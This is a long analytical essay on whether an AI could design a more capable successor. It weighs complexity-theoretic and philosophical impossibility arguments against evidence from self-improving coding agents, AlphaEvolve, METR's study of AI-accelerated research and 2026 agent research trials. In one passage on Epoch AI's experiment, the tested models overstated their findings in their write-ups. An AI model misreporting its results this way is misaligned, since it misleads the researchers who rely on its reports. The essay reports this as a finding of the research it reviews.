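Anyone who argues that designing a general intelligence is intractable has to explain how evolution produced human intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy attempts this in the LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design*. Kosoy treats design as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the computation required grows exponentially with the program's length. The evidence is a set of analogies. A general intelligence would be a "magic wand" for all problems, much as a fast method for one NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem whose solutions are quick to check) would give fast methods for all the others. Kosoy also points out that Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction takes about T·2ᵀ steps when restricted to programs that run for at most T steps.

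On this account, evolution succeeded by luck. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable event happens somewhere, and observers exist only in the places where this one happened. Kosoy suggests that the mind has a hard module, which appeared by chance in our ape-like ancestors, and an easy one, which natural selection then improved. If so, people cannot create a general AI from scratch. They would have to reverse-engineer the brain, keep the hard module and improve the easy one.

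Kosoy calls the argument handwaving, and admits in a later note that its treatment of observer selection is badly oversimplified. A commenter objected that complex objects aren't necessarily hard to produce, since anyone can get a random string of high Kolmogorov complexity by tossing coins. Kosoy replied that the post uses Leonid Levin's version of the measure, which also counts the logarithm of the running time. This doesn't answer the objection, because random strings have high complexity by Levin's measure too. The difficulty of the design task depends on how rare good designs are and whether a search can approach them gradually.

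In reply to another comment, Kosoy conceded that the design task could require exponential computation in general while human-level AI remained feasible. Developers have since trained language models that work across many subjects, without reverse-engineering a brain. Kosoy could fairly answer that these models learned from human writing, and so borrowed from the solution evolution had already found.

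Guerzhoy (2026) uses the same problem to argue against sceptics. Suppose that people are physical systems, that physical processes produced them, and that producing them is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. But nobody has proved that producing people is intractable if P ≠ NP, and rejecting that premise avoids the choice.

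The numbers are a reason to give up Kosoy's hard module. Yudkowsky used an estimate of 10⁴⁴ organisms, which would have given evolution enough trials to test every string of 146 bits. Mahoney put the information in human genes at 10⁷ bits, so blind search could not have found an intelligent design unless such designs are very common. Natural selection isn't blind in this sense, because it keeps partial successes and builds on them. It may still have needed some luck, but far less than the hard module requires.

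Kosoy's conclusion is also compatible with self-improvement, because an AI that already has the hard module can copy it with almost no computation and work on the rest.

### What the arguments assume

P versus NP remains open. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal conjecture from the practical hope that we can efficiently find whatever we can efficiently check. It argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. If that is right, P ≠ NP could be true and still make little difference to what designers can do.

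A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The number of steps may still be huge. If the exponent were √n, for example, a case with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

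Naam's calculation and the e^(y² − x²) example do not depend on either conjecture, because both apply algebra to an assumed level of difficulty. However, Naam also called the travelling salesman problem exponential, and the hypothesis no longer supports that description.

The argument about circuits and memory needs P ≠ NP in its "strong sense", which the commenter never defines. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the best-known way to make that phrase exact, so anyone reviving the argument has to find another definition. Kosoy's conjecture needs at least P ≠ NP if a fast program can rate the intelligence of other programs, because P = NP would then provide a fast way to find the best program of any given length. It also needs a reason to expect the task to take exponential time in particular, and the analogy with NP-complete problems is now a weaker reason than before.

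Van Rooij's theorem assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast methods even with the help of random numbers, which is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP. It does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that learning in situations of real-world complexity must take an "astronomical" amount of resources, but this does not follow from NP-hardness. For example, a method that takes n^(log₂ log₂ n) steps counts as intractable because that number grows faster than any fixed power of n, yet for n = 10,000 it is about 10¹⁵ steps, which the largest supercomputers can carry out in less than a second.

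## Deciding whether designing is like running an algorithm

Arguments about the resources design requires treat it as a computation that turns a problem into a finished product. Many people who claim that no mind can design its equal more specifically picture a designer that holds a complete model of its successor and computes a complete specification from it. Their argument rests on two doubtful premises, that a designer needs a complete model of what it designs and that no mind can hold a complete model of anything as complex as itself.

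### Hayek's argument

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Hayek tried to prove the premise about models. In his theory, the nervous system perceives by sorting events into classes and explains by building models, a more elaborate kind of sorting. He argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than the objects it classifies. If so, a brain can explain only things simpler than itself, so it can never fully explain its own workings.

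In the proof, a machine sorts objects by n yes-or-no properties. These properties can combine in 2ⁿ ways, and the machine must respond differently to each combination. With 20 properties, it needs 1,048,576 responses. Hayek measures an object's complexity by its number of properties and the machine's by its number of responses, so by these measures the machine is far more complex than the objects it sorts.

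The number of detectors in a machine is different from the number of displays it can distinguish. Suppose a machine has only 20 detectors, each with a lamp that shows yes or no. If we point them at the lamps of an identical machine, they can distinguish all 1,048,576 of its possible displays. Distinguishing displays is less than explaining them, but Turing's universal machine can also imitate machines larger than itself by working through their descriptions.

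Another of Hayek's examples is a calculator that shows numbers up to 999,999,999. The number of different additions it can perform is far larger than that, so he concludes that nobody can use it to work out how many operations it can perform. But if we count only sums of two different numbers, the answer is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. That has 18 digits, so anyone with a pencil can work it out on the calculator in two halves, nine digits at a time.

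Hayek may still be right that a mind cannot predict everything it will do. A mind that knew its next decision in advance could decide the opposite, much as the program in Turing's proof does the opposite of what the halting checker predicts. The blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* reports that Hayek saw the mind's inability to explain itself as a general case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

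However, Hayek did not accept the impossibility claim. He wrote that if people knew the principle on which the brain operates, they might be able to build a machine that fully reproduces its action and predicts what it will do. He compared this to building a calculator, whose makers know its results will follow the rules they built in but cannot say what those results will be. So Hayek, the classic source for the premise about models, rejected the premise that a designer needs a complete model.

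### Making something without a complete model

Hayek points out that people who understand how clocks work can build one even if they can't predict exactly how fast it will run. They can then compare it with another clock and adjust it, using measurement to make up for what their model lacked.

Some designs need detailed models, but a model can run more slowly than the thing it represents. Engineers simulate new chips on existing ones, and it can take hours to simulate a few microseconds. They also divide the work. Probably nobody has ever understood every part of a space shuttle or a large operating system, but drawings and records contain the details that no single engineer remembers. Hayek's limit applies to a brain that has to explain itself unaided, whereas engineers design complicated machines with the help of simulations, records and other people.

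These replies have drawbacks. A simulation that runs a billion times slower than a brain takes about 32 years to simulate one second of thought. Dividing the work also creates faults where the parts meet, because nobody understands the whole design.

### Design as trial and selection

Critics of the picture describe design as a cycle of proposing something, building it, measuring how well it works, and keeping what works. W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist who asked whether machines could amplify intelligence, gave an early and careful version of this account in 1956.

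Ashby starts by observing that producing answers is easy. One equation in his paper has 13 symbols, which take 73 bits to write in a simple code. If we record whether each molecule in a cubic centimetre of air turns left or right after a collision, and treat the results as random bits, that equation appears over a hundred thousand times a second. Every false equation of the same length appears too. The hard part is selecting the right answer, so Ashby treats problem-solving as selection.

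He considers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. He suggests that medieval engineers must have argued similarly that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running, because the small effort of shovelling coal releases the coal's much larger energy. Selection can also work in two stages. Someone who needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit choice between them. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

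The secretary's selection depends on the directory, just as the stoker's power depends on the coal. Ashby's measure also counts how much a system selects and ignores how hard the selection is. Few people would say that looking up a number takes 15.6 times as much intelligence as choosing a plumber. His argument refutes the principle that a product can never select more than its designer did, but it does not by itself show that the product is more intelligent in any ordinary sense.

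Ashby had built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat. Four connected units each moved a needle, and whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its own settings until they did. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers and did not know in advance which would work.

Ashby admitted that blind search can take too long. If a design has 1,000 components with 100 options each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to test. But if a designer can test each component separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which take a little over a day at one per second. Real problems lie between these extremes, and he thought that many of them break up into parts at least some of the time. A designer can also improve a design step by step when small changes in it cause small changes in performance, as they mostly do in aircraft.

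Evolution is the largest example of trial and selection. Mutation creates variants, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and their offspring inherit the differences. This process produced people even though no designer had a model of a human being. A defender of the claim can reply that evolution isn't an intelligence, but it would be strange if an intelligent designer, who can copy that process and improve on it, could not produce human minds too.

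David Chalmers argued more boldly that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people will be able to do so before long. According to Prinz (2012), Chalmers also suggests that people could simulate evolutionary pressure to get machines more intelligent than themselves. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, answer that nobody knows how to build the drive to survive into a machine, and that evolution is more complex than the minds it produced, so it must be harder to emulate. This is a fair objection to Chalmers's claim that people will succeed "before long", but it is weaker against trial and selection in general, because a designer can propose and test designs without reproducing the history of life.

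Trained neural networks come closer to deliberate design. The developers write a program that repeatedly makes predictions, measures the errors and adjusts the network's weights to reduce them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A person setting one per second would need about 5,500 years, and nobody knew beforehand what most of the weights should be.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this example too. They argue that whenever engineers build a working device by trial and error, somebody can also give a mathematical model of it, and that a trained network is an algorithm. That is true, but training produces the algorithm, so the developers did not have it when they began. The impossibility claim assumes that a designer must have a complete model in advance.

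### When the designer is a computer

Theorems about algorithms apply to design when the designer is a computer. A program that proposes candidates, tests them and keeps the best is following an algorithm, however messy the search looks. If it takes its random numbers from a fixed formula and tests its candidates in a simulation, the whole process is a single computation with no outside input once it starts. Using truly random numbers instead would still not let it solve the halting problem. Some critics say these theorems have no bearing on design because design is not algorithmic, but if design were beyond algorithms, no AI could do it.

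But two features of design limit what the theorems imply. The first is that a designer can take in information from outside. Suppose a machine has 20 dials with 100 positions each, and a short program has to find settings that make the machine run well. The program contains no information about how the machine works. It tries every position of the first dial, measures the machine's output, keeps the best position and goes on to the next dial. If the dials don't affect each other, it finds the best of 10⁴⁰ combinations in 2,000 measurements. The settings it finds can contain up to 133 bits of information that were not in the program.

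The program is an algorithm, but the design came partly from the machine. Accordingly, the editor's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's papers, calls the true designer of a machine its explicit designer together with the environment. A sceptic could answer that the program and its environment may together form one large computation. If so, a limit on closed systems applies to the two together, and the program can still learn whatever the environment contains.

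A designer also does not have to succeed every time. If the dials affect each other, the program may get stuck on poor settings, and an engineer can restart it from different ones or give up on that machine. Turing's and Rice's theorems allow a method that works on some problems, fails on others, and sometimes produces a design better than its own. Such a method may still be hopeless on a particular task, and only evidence about that task can show whether it is.

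### Do minds exceed algorithms?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human minds can do things no algorithm can. If they are right, no program will ever equal a person, however people go about designing it. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out the argument in five steps, which concern statements that a computer could refute by finding a single counterexample, such as "this program never stops":

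1. Suppose that a program M proves exactly the statements of this kind that an ideal mathematician H can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement G of this kind that M does not prove.
3. If H can recognise that M never proves a false statement, H can conclude that G is true.
4. So H can prove something that M cannot.
5. This works for any M, so no program matches H.

The third step is the weak one. H might match some program M without being able to recognise that M never proves a false statement. Reinhardt's theorem, which Alexander relies on, gives a reason to expect this limitation, since an idealised agent of the sort Alexander studies cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. H's advantage also doesn't depend on being human, because a second program that has "M proves only true statements" as an axiom can prove G too.

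The argument also works only if H never accepts a false statement, but real mathematicians sometimes do. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, proposed a set of axioms as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Defenders can reply that H is an idealisation of human ability, but then a machine could fall short of H and still be better at mathematics than anyone alive.

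Even if Lucas and Penrose's argument succeeded, it would only establish a difference between machines and people. It would not show that a machine cannot design a better machine, so it cannot prove that self-improvement stops after the first AI.

In 2024 Mind Matters published an argument that does address that step. It concerns partial halting detectors, programs that can tell for some programs whether they stop. The article claims that such a detector can only come from a more powerful one, so an AI cannot build a detector slightly better than its own and the singularity will not occur. It says the human mind escapes this limit because it has a "transcendent origin".

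The premise is false, for the same reason that every compiler can be improved. For any partial detector F that never gives a wrong answer, Turing's construction yields a program D that runs for ever and for which F gives no answer. A new detector can recognise D, answer "never stops", and treat every other program as F does. A short program can write this detector from the text of F. The gain is tiny, but it contradicts the article's claim that no gain was possible.

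In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), the logician Selmer Bringsjord also rejects the singularity as a "mathematical impossibility" and mentions Gödel in support. He had just described a version in which the gap between machine and human intelligence becomes infinite. A proof that the gap cannot be infinite would still allow a finite gap too large for people to close.

An abstract by Bringsjord (2011) argues that belief in the singularity is closer to religious faith than to science. It criticizes abstract arguments for the singularity, and this criticism does not depend on the state of technology. It also observes that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use natural language. That observation was reasonable evidence in 2011, but language models have since made it obsolete.

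Bringsjord was also to write the "No" side of a planned debate book, *Will AI Succeed?* The draft of the "Yes" side argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could establish that some part of thinking is beyond computation, and that no such proof is generally accepted, as Turing's is. The lack of an accepted proof is a good reason not to treat the question as settled against AI, but it does not show that thinking is computable, because a claim can be true before anybody proves it.

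### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that minds break the laws of physics. Their argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* is that people cannot write down the mathematics they would need to engineer one. Simplified, it runs as follows:

1. An artificial general intelligence must be at least comparable to human intelligence.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
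3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is one.

They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They argue that this rules out the singularity too, because a self-improving AI would at first need to persuade people to help it, and only a general intelligence could do that. They compare the idea to a perpetual motion machine. In their view, engineers cannot match even a crow's general intelligence.

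Their 2021 paper explains what makes a system complex in this sense. The variables that describe it change over time, as when a child learns to swim. Its behaviour, like that of children in a playground, does not settle into a stable pattern that an observer could extract from long enough records. It also changes with its surroundings. Data from such a system therefore never represent its future properly, and a machine trained on them will eventually encounter something the data did not prepare it for.

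This is a real difficulty for anyone who builds AI, but "impossible" is too strong. The paper limits its conclusion to today's mathematics, a restriction that Turing's proof does not need. The second premise also assumes the same picture of design in another form, since it requires the designer to reproduce the one mind we know and excludes other ways to achieve the same abilities.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, argues both points. People deal with storms and stock markets using rough, often faulty approximations. If that counts as coping, a machine can cope without an accurate model, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either. Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same kind. Nobody can predict exactly when and where a given hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally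 do. Similarly, an AI could have human-level intelligence without matching any individual brain. Simon adds that neural networks show several features of complex systems during training, so a machine may be able to have the complexity that brains have.

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machine learning could not produce a program that converses spontaneously over a longer period, because recorded conversations are never adequate training data. They gave a self-driving car in dense downtown San Francisco traffic as another example of a machine facing situations nobody could model. Language models now hold long, varied conversations after training on such data, and driverless taxis carry passengers in San Francisco. Both still make mistakes in unusual situations, as the theory implies, but so do people. In 2025 Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition that applies the argument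 to models such as ChatGPT. To defend the argument, they have to say which ability these systems still lack and why more training could not supply it.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the role of the environment

François Chollet's 2017 essay starts from a different premise, that intelligence is not a property of brains alone. In the passages MIRI quotes, he argues that a human mind needs a human body, upbringing and culture. A human brain in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact never acquire language. Improving only the brain is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. Chollet writes that civilisation as a whole may eventually create a superhuman AI, but that this AI will be no more able than any single person to design something greater than itself.

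He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the average includes worlds without any pattern, and we don't live in one. If a coin has landed heads M times and tails N times, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule does well for a coin with any fixed bias and loses very little if the coin is fair. A person is more general because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. Methods can therefore differ greatly in generality in our world, even though they all tie when averaged over all possible worlds.

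Yudkowsky grants that a mind needs some experience of its environment to learn anything specific, but that doesn't mean it needs a great deal, or decades to collect it. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had learned about Go. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

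Yudkowsky's example of AlphaGo Zero is less conclusive than he suggests. The rules of Go perfectly simulate everything a Go player has to deal with, and running them takes very little computation, whereas a designer of drugs or chips has to wait for experiments. Still, AlphaGo Zero refutes the principle that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has built up. Yudkowsky also mentions that Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online, so combining more minds does not always produce a better one.

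Chollet is right that designers depend on tools, records and other people, which counts against the idea that an AI could improve itself by thought alone. But an AI can use the same tools and records, so this dependence does not prevent it from designing something better. The dependence could slow the process if experiments are slow, but neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measures by how much.

### Hall's threshold

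J. Storrs Hall asked whether there is a level of learning ability above which a system can improve itself without limit. Hall calls this "universality", by analogy with computers, which can all run the same programs once they have a few basic abilities and enough time and memory. People might be able to build their equals and still fall below this level.

One argument against universality is that people may have a limit like that of chimpanzees, which learn a great deal but will never create an AI as clever as themselves, however long they work on it. Another is that every learner needs a bias towards some kinds of pattern, because learning with only a weak bias is too slow to be useful. Strengthening the bias speeds up learning but narrows what can be learned.

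On the other side, people have spread over the whole planet and chimpanzees have not, although their genes are very similar. Hall thinks that such a large difference in results calls for a difference in kind, and that a general learning ability would explain it. He finds the argument from science most convincing. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, but the scientific community replaces its members and its theories, and there is no apparent limit to what it can learn. If people can build one machine as able as a scientist, they can build a community of such machines.

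Hall concludes that universality is possible and that the scientific community has it, while the average individual may fall just short. He notes that only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He suggests that a faster AI of average ability might just get a lot of work done, while one at the level of a research scientist could keep improving itself. On this view, self-improvement needs many high-level AIs, so it would start later and proceed more slowly than in Good's scenario of a single machine.

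The argument from science suggests universality but doesn't prove it. Science has advanced for a few centuries without an apparent ceiling, but there could still be one further up, and its growth has come from a larger population and better instruments as well as better ideas. Hall's threshold is also a conjecture, and we have no test for which side of it a system is on. But if a scientific community can improve its own methods without limit, a community of machines with the same abilities and access to experiments should be able to as well. Anyone who denies this has to name something people contribute that the machines couldn't.

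## Comparing the claim with what AI systems have designed

Programs that print their own text already refute reading (1), that no designer ever produces its equal. Most sceptics mean a stronger version, that no AI can do the work of designing a system at least as able as itself across a broad range of tasks. One clear case would refute that too, but no number of failures would prove it, because a later system might succeed. No experiment can refute reading (4), that every chain of improvements ends, because a chain that has improved for eighty generations could still stall at the eighty-first.

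### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it act on a computer. The program had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Since the program is itself a set of files, the agent can edit it. Each round has four steps:

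1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt.

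The Polyglot result also shows how testing can overstate a successor's ability. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks weren't easier in general. Picking the top scorer from many noisy tests favours agents that got lucky, and nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full set. The rest seems real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although its search had used no Polyglot tasks.

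The later agents also appear to have been better designers. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent always did the designing, and its early gains tapered off quickly. People had supplied the same model and tests in both versions, so the difference is evidence that the agents' changes to themselves made them better at making further changes. In the main SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a designer that required improvement at every step would have discarded both.

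The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. This partly supports the objection that the intelligence is in the model, which the machine never changed. But the code also matters. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. The newer model did not raise the original code's score, so the gain came from the evolved code. Better code can improve a given model's results only so far, however, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits their system. They left it to future work to have an agent retrain its own model.

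This is a counterexample to reading (1) if m is the share of these tasks that an agent solves, because a designer has produced a successor that scores higher than the designer does. It is not a counterexample if m is the ability of the model alone, which has not improved.

### AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also proposes changes and tests them, but it usually works on programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. A language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. The language model then draws on the high-scoring programs in the next round.

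A typical product of AlphaEvolve does one job, such as scheduling work in a data centre, and cannot design anything. So AlphaEvolve doesn't refute reading (1), although it can contribute to self-improvement indirectly. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's uses. These kernels do much of the arithmetic in a neural network, so a faster one can make the next model cheaper to train. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on one company's closed system.

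People contribute a good deal to these successes. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's users write the problem statement and a first, naive program, and experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. The search is automatic once someone has defined success, which can be most of the work.

More recent systems keep fewer parts fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, which should help identify agents that score badly but have good descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

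Other agents change how a model is trained. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in a target model, one at a time. They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on the target for about 30 minutes. According to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, the agents improved the target on all ten benchmarks without making it worse overall, and their best method beat what experienced researchers proposed in about six hours. People still had to make sure the benchmarks measured the right things.

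In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (October 2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI makes researchers more productive and that powerful models can train and improve smaller ones, but he sees no clear evidence yet of more autonomous self-improvement. A powerful model that improves a smaller one has not designed its equal. A clear counterexample to the claim would be an AI that trained a new model more capable than itself without human help.

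### AI's part in making the next models

AI companies use their current models to build more capable ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much this speeds up work at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and had access to internal data, including results for unreleased models.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*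 (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain. If this means four-fifths of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

In informal polls, employees gave much higher figures, putting their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

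There are also reasons for caution about the main estimate. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The case for a lasting acceleration also depends on models the public cannot test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

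Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even for those who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

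Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that an AI designed its successor, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still set the priorities and judged the results, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.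 The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A 46% success rate is very useful to a researcher who can discard the failures, but much less useful to an agent working alone. If a project required five such tasks in a row, and failures were independent and nobody corrected them, the agent would complete it only about 2% of the time.

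### Research that agents failed to do

Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents can do AI research without people to direct them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, which asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups.

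Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Their results are hard to interpret because the models had already been exposed to the human method. This makes their improvement less impressive and their failure to fully solve the task more surprising.

This test is demanding because the human method is a success picked from a large field in which most ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. But someone in the field did find it, and a system that is to replace the field has to find methods this good at least occasionally.

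Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions with no score to optimise from two unpublished papers. They gave each paper's questions to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, one agent-written paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

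The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty machines, but their research judgement was much worse. They gave up promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures.

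LaForge's argument is about a designer that can write improvements but can't recognise them. These agents had nearly the opposite problem. Their reviewing program never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

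The study is small and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, but with scores this low, that probably made little difference. A larger uncertainty is how far the result applies to the companies that build the strongest models. As Kirgis and colleagues say, it isn't known how much of their work is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well. The models have also improved since the summer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from late November, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

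These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. An assistant that does the engineering can greatly speed up a research team even if it has poor judgement about what to try, as long as the team has good judgement.

### Who designed the successor?

A defender of the impossibility claim can accept all this evidence and reply that people and AI designed the new models together, so no AI has designed its equal. This seems right as a description of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

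But the reply doesn't defend the claim as a statement about every intelligence. The designer could be a whole company, meaning its researchers together with their current model. When the researchers replace that model with a better one, this changes the company, and if METR is right, the company then improves its models faster than before. A system of people and machines would then have produced a more able system, which the claim rules out. The defender therefore has to restrict the claim to AI working without people, and explain what people supply that AI cannot.

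"Without people" also needs a definition. A fair rule is to allow any human help before the system starts running and none afterwards. People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, chose its tests and supplied its model. If that makes them co-designers of everything it later produced, then no person has ever designed anything alone either, because every engineer depends on teachers and other people's tools.

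An experiment could then separate the two contributions. Call the current model M₀. The experimenters fix the training data, the time and the computing budget in advance, and use them in four ways:

- **M₀ alone:** copies of M₀ design and train a new model, and nobody intervenes.
- **People alone:** researchers do the same job without AI.
- **People with M₀:** they work together as they do now.
- **No designer:** a script reruns M₀'s original training recipe with the whole budget.

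The last version shows how much improvement comes from using more computation. Every new model has to start from random weights, since otherwise M₀ could submit a copy of itself. After training ends, an outside group writes tasks and scores all the models on them, including M₀. Some tasks should be open-ended, with judges who don't know which model did the work.

A second round would test whether the new model is a better designer. M₁, the model that M₀ made alone, gets the same job and budget as M₀ had, and M₀ gets another attempt for comparison. If M₁ repeatedly produces the better successor, design ability has increased along with the test scores. Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they kept their first agent as the permanent designer.

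The experimenters would need to record every intervention. Kirgis and colleagues tried to leave their agents alone but intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The extension helped the agents, because it prompted those that had already stopped to continue. For the version with people and M₀ together, a useful checklist is Epoch AI's catalogue of over sixty tasks in AI research, which rates how far current systems automate each one.

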